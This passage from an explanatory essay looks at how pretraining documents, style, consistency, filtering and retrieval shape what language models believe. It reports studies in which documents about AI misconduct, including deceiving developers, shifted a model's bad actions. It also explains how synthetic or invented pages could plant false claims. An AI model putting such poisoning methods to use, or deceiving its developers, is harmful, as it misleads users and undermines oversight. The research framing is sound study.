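| Ordinary training samples | Score after documents | Score after questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

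The advantage was gone after 5,000 samples, partly because the other model had improved. Ordinary instruction training shouldn't teach concern for animals, so clear, complete answers presumably also raise the test score. Even so, the model trained on documents lost about 25 points.

Tice and colleagues got a much more durable result, which persisted through finetuning on 2.15 million conversations and then preference training on 270,000 pairs of answers. With a system prompt that asked for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on documents about good conduct chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model pretrained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last 1 per cent of training before finetuning worked nearly as well as spreading them throughout, and used about a tenth as much synthetic text. After all the later training,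 the model given the documents late chose the bad action 15 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for the model given them throughout.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their results differ from those of Tice and colleagues because they trained a model that had already learned to follow instructions, while Tice and colleagues started from models that had not. That can't be the whole explanation, because Brazilek and Tidmarsh also started from a model without instruction training in their experiment on the link to AI, and supervised finetuning still greatly reduced its concern for animals. Tice and colleagues also used far more text. Their smallest dose was about 500 million tokens, roughly a hundred times what Brazilek and Tidmarsh used. The tests differed too, and it may be easier for a model to keep choosing the right option from two than to keep raising animal welfare unprompted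 in open answers.

The later training in the study by Tice and colleagues may also have done unusually little to change what the documents taught. Its safety examples mostly concerned users who ask for dangerous or abusive material, not AI systems that deceive their developers. A company that trained its model directly on such deception might override the documents' effect, whether they had made deception more or less likely.

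Later training can reverse the direction of an effect. The model pretrained on extra documents about bad conduct was the worst of the four before finetuning, but afterwards it chose the bad action less often than the model pretrained on ordinary text. This did not happen with every training schedule, and documents about bad conduct added late in training could leave a lasting increase in bad actions. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that represents bad conduct more clearly may be easier to train away from it. By the same reasoning, documents that promote an unpopular opinion could help a developer train a model to reject that opinion.

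When a finished chatbot shows no sign of an opinion that many of its training documents promoted, the documents may never have changed the model's views, or later training may have hidden the change. Researchers can tell which happened by testing the model before and after each stage of training, as Ceron and colleagues did with OLMo 3. For most commercial models, only the developer can run that test.

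## What can an author change besides the number of documents?

Some writers already write partly for language models. On a well-covered subject they can't match the volume of existing text, so they hope that content or style will make up for it. Researchers have tested formal style, agreement between documents, credible sources and variety. Each helps in some setting, but the measured effects look far too small to make up for having a hundredth as many documents. An author gains much more by choosing a question that nobody has answered.

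### What do people who write for models hope for?

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen thinks much of the value of writing today lies in getting text into training data. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Gwern, why should you write?* (2024) quotes him as saying he would pay to make sure his website is included. He thinks text in early training sets could have a lasting influence because future models may learn partly from text that earlier models wrote.

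In *Writing for LLMs So They Listen*, Branwen (2024) advises writing down what nobody has recorded. He recommends practical know-how, failures, personal oddities and undocumented cultures, and warns against politics, current news and facts that are easy to look up. His ideal text is a farmer's account of how he built a fence, including the materials he rejected and what broke, written in an African language almost absent from the web. Branwen isn't sure the advice will last, and suggests that before long only unrecorded observations and the most specialised research may be worth writing for a model.

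The economist Tyler Cowen is more hopeful about persuasion. In his Bloomberg column *If You Are Reading This, AI, Please Be Kind* (2025), he argues that shifting a model's view even slightly increases a writer's influence, because more and more people will ask models questions. He also suggests that models may favour writers who treat them as important, as scholars tend to cite those who cite them, but he calls this conjecture. His last motive is a kind of immortality, since a writer's great-grandchildren could learn what the writer thought from a model that has read enough of the writer's work.

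In *Writing For The AIs*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander doubts that arguments will change a model's beliefs or values. He asks whether a good essay in favour of atheism would make future models more likely to be atheists. He expects companies to train their models to be neutral on religion, regardless of what is on the web. Without that training, one essay would barely affect a model that averaged all the text it had read, including thousands of years of religious writing. A superintelligent model that reasoned through the question itself wouldn't need the essay. Alexander asks what theory of AI motivation would fall between these extremes, so that a well-written essay could make a difference.

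His objection to averaging restates the frequency formula, and the earlier arithmetic supports it for opinions. His point about company training also has some support, although in one experiment, documents about how an AI behaves had effects that lasted through later training. But both of his extremes assume that the essay offers only an argument. Even a superintelligence that could presumably work out the case for atheism unaided couldn't work out which fence posts had broken on a particular farm.

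Alexander accepts that writers can teach models what they know, and says that ChatGPT sometimes refers him to his own old posts. He thinks this will not last, because models will soon be able to review the evidence on a topic as well as he can. He also dislikes the idea of imposing his values on people in the distant future, even if it would work.

### How much web text reaches a model at all?

Branwen and Cowen both tell authors to make their text free to read. That is necessary, but developers discard most of the web text they collect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much text from public comment sections would end up in a training set built with the tools behind Dolma 3, a public pretraining collection. About 72 per cent of comments survived the conversion of web pages to plain text. Of the remaining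 pages with ordinary comments, about 7 per cent passed the filters for format, language and quality, so roughly 5 comments in 100 would reach the model.

A page on an author's own website may survive filtering more often than that. The filters keep or discard whole pages, so a good comment on a poor page is lost. Much of the loss occurs because the pipeline keeps only text that it classifies as English, so it would also discard Branwen's ideal essay about the fence, which isn't in English. Developers of multilingual models must use different language filters, and commercial developers rarely publish their filters, so an author can't know how likely a particular page is to be kept.

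### Does formal, well-spelled text count for more?

When two texts disagree, their style can affect which one a model learns from. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of details, such as birthplace, university and employer. For each person, five short biographies in one style supported the first set, and five in another style supported the second. After finetuning Llama 2 7B on all the biographies, the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to short statements based on each set.

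| Styles in conflict | Statements on which the model favoured the first style |
|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% |
| Good spelling against poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% |

The preference was strongest for dates of birth, at about 75 to 80 per cent in the first four rows, and much weaker for employers. It grew with model size and also appeared in two Chinese models.

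Li and colleagues suggest that models have learned which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of their training data. To test this, they attributed the biographies to invented newspapers and, for some of the people, added more biographies that mostly agreed with one group of newspapers. The model then preferred that group's version for other people too, even though the training data had only one biography of them from each side. Equal support for both styles removed the model's preference for newspaper style over novels, and giving the novels nine times as much support reversed it.

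If ordinary pretraining works the same way, a local newsletter's accurate reports of well-known events may lead a model to give somewhat more weight to the one fact that only the newsletter reports. A model could give less weight to claims from a website that mainly disputes textbooks, since most of what the site publishes disagrees with other text. Li and colleagues tested only finetuning on invented biographies, so both predictions are speculative.

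These results also bear on some of Branwen's advice. He suspects that models learn less from fiction than from the same amount of nonfiction, because they treat a novel's facts as true only inside the novel. The weakness of novel-style biographies fits that suspicion, although they still won more than a third of the comparisons. He also advises authors to say whether an example is right or wrong before presenting it, because a model predicts text in order and would otherwise learn the error first. In the newspaper experiment, the model's internal representations separated the two groups of sources only when the source's name came at the start of the biography.

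Branwen is not very concerned about spelling mistakes in a text that contains new information. That seems reasonable if nothing contradicts the text, although Li and colleagues found that their model learned well-spelled biographies faster even when nothing contradicted them.

### Do models discount claims that don't fit together?

Inconsistency might reveal that an account is false. Krestnikov tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so correct and wrong solutions were equally common. The errors were random in one set of training texts, while in another a single false rule produced the wrong solution to every problem of the same type.

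He measured how much probability the model gave the correct solution, compared with all the wrong solutions the errors could have produced:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ)]

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50 per cent. Adding up the probabilities of the wrong solutions matters because random errors split the probability among several answers, as the rival builders of the clock did. The correct solution could be more probable than each wrong one even if the model had no overall preference for the truth.

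In a model with 86 million parameters, correct solutions scored 59.0 per cent against solutions with random errors. Against solutions that followed one consistent false rule, they scored 48.8 per cent, or 49.3 when the competing solutions were equally long. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed the same difference, scoring about 55 to 57 per cent against random errors and 49 to 51 against the false rule. So the models modestly favoured correct solutions over random errors, but not over the consistent false rule.

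The one exception was a false rule that added a fixed amount to the first multiplication and left the remaining steps correct. With this rule, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 55.6 per cent of the time. Krestnikov doesn't know why this rule behaved differently. He has also withdrawn an earlier claim that models reject a false system more strongly the longer its description is.

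Krestnikov ran a similar test on Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing names consistently throughout the altered copies, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". After training on equal amounts of true and altered text, the models preferred the true version of a new paragraph in only 46 to 49 per cent of pairs. But these small models were trained on nothing else, whereas a commercial model's training data would also include much other text about France and Japan that conflicts with the altered copies.

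Consistency therefore lets an account keep its share of the training text but doesn't increase it. The models preferred the false solution in 72 per cent of pairs when 60 per cent of the mathematical solutions followed the false rule, and in 90 per cent when 80 per cent did. When Li and colleagues set equal numbers of newspaper and social media texts against each other in four models, one model preferred newspaper style in 77 per cent of comparisons and the others in 57 to 61 per cent. The models and tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but good style may help about as much as a small advantage in numbers, and less than a fourfold one.

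Critics who agree only that an established account is wrong should therefore expect to do worse than critics who agree on a replacement, because ten critics with ten different replacements split their share among ten claims.

### Which features of the documents helped to implant a belief?

The apparent credibility of a source made little difference when Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims. Models believed the claims about equally whether the synthetic documents were rewritten to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken belief on some tests, particularly when the model had to compare two detailed technical accounts. But this rewriting also made the documents more generic, so the vocabulary may not have been the cause.

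The researchers began with documents that were vague, contradicted the intended account in places and contained unfilled placeholders. Revising them to state the claim directly, or to agree with the account, substantially increased the model's belief. Making them look more realistic had much less effect.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results on style. Li and colleagues trained their model on two versions of each fact at once, so style could help determine which one it adopted. The documents from Slocum and colleagues all supported the same version, so there was no conflict to resolve. With 40,000 documents per claim, belief in the more plausible claims may also have been too strong for a credible name to add much.

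Slocum and colleagues also tested variety, keeping the number of documents at 40,000 but changing how many different ideas the documents came from. At one extreme, every document paraphrased a single description. Variety made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions about the claim, but it greatly improved the model's use of the claim in indirect tasks. An author who wants a model to apply knowledge, and not just repeat it, would do better to write an interview, a repair guide and an account of a failed job than three versions of the same article.

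A source's reputation matters more when a model reads conflicting texts while answering. Schuster (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models with invented sources and found that they preferred information from governments and newspapers to that from individuals and social media. Repeating a claim from the less credible source could reverse that preference. A correction method reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79 per cent, so repetition would be less useful to authors if developers adopted the method.

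Cowen also argues, according to The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, that authors who write for models can leave out introductory background because the models already have it. This advice applies only to familiar subjects, since models have no background on an unrecorded one. The earlier finding that models learn little about rare entities suggests that an author introducing an unrecorded subject should supply plenty of background and connect the subject to places, materials and people the model has already learned about.

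### What can two honest authors expect?

Suppose a writer documents how a few families in one valley split and dry willow for eel traps, which nobody has recorded before. A historian disputes the textbook claim that plague emptied a famous medieval port, which 20,000 documents repeat, and argues that people left because the river moved. Each author publishes 100 pages, and a developer trains a new model on all of them.

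By the frequency formula, the historian's explanation gets a probability of 100/20,100, or about 0.5 per cent. Better writing might make each of the historian's pages count as *w* ordinary ones:

*p* = *wn*/(*wn* + *N*)

Nobody has measured *w* for a real author. If it were 1.5, the probability would rise to 0.7 per cent. Even if it were 10, which is far more than the experiments on style suggest, the probability would be only 4.8 per cent. For the probability to reach one half, each page would have to count as 200.

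The willow writer's account has no rival, so its share is 100 per cent whatever the value of *w*, but too few of its pages may reach the model. If only 5 per cent of all pages survive filtering, the historian has 5 pages against 1,000 opposing documents, and the probability is still about 0.5 per cent. The willow writer also has 5 pages left, and the tiny models in the earlier experiment rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Filtering therefore does more harm to an author with no rivals. Such an author would benefit from publishing on several established sites, or from persuading a museum and a local newspaper to write their own accounts.

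The historian may do better by answering a narrower question. Suppose the historian dates the silt in the old harbour and finds that the harbour filled up forty years before the plague arrived. Nobody has published a date for the silt, so this claim has no more competitors than the willow writer's.

| | Willow traps | Why the port emptied | Age of the harbour silt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier documents that answer the question | 0 | 20,000 | 0 |
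| Share after 100 new pages | 100% | 0.5% | 100% |
| Pages left if 5% of all text survives | 5 | 5, against 1,000 | 5 |
| Pages a search is likely to return | Mostly the author's | Mostly the textbook account | Mostly the author's |

A model could learn the date and still say that plague emptied the port, but it could then mention the silt when a user asks for evidence against that explanation. The date is also easier to fit with what the model has learned, since harbours do fill with silt and there could still have been a plague. New evidence also gives other historians something to discuss, which a hundredth restatement of the argument is unlikely to do. Their articles would add documents that the first historian didn't have to write.

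Planting a claim through retrieval takes far fewer pages. One page about the willow traps may be enough if a user asks about the traps and the search engine finds the page. The earlier test with invented claims suggests that the page would work better on an established site.

If a user asked a general question about the port, the historian's page would compete with many better-known ones. Even if the chatbot received it, the chatbot would also receive textbook pages repeating the rival claim, and earlier tests suggest that the answer might not mention the disagreement. A question about the silt would be much more likely to bring up the historian's page, probably with a link that lets the user judge the evidence.

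Someone who made up the willow traps would have the same advantages as someone who documented them. Next-word training doesn't check whether the traps exist, and invented pages can also be clear, consistent and varied. If 100 invented pages reached the training data before anyone objected, a single correction would still leave them as about 99 per cent of the relevant documents. The correction would have a better chance in retrieval, where a chatbot might read it alongside only one or two of the invented pages.
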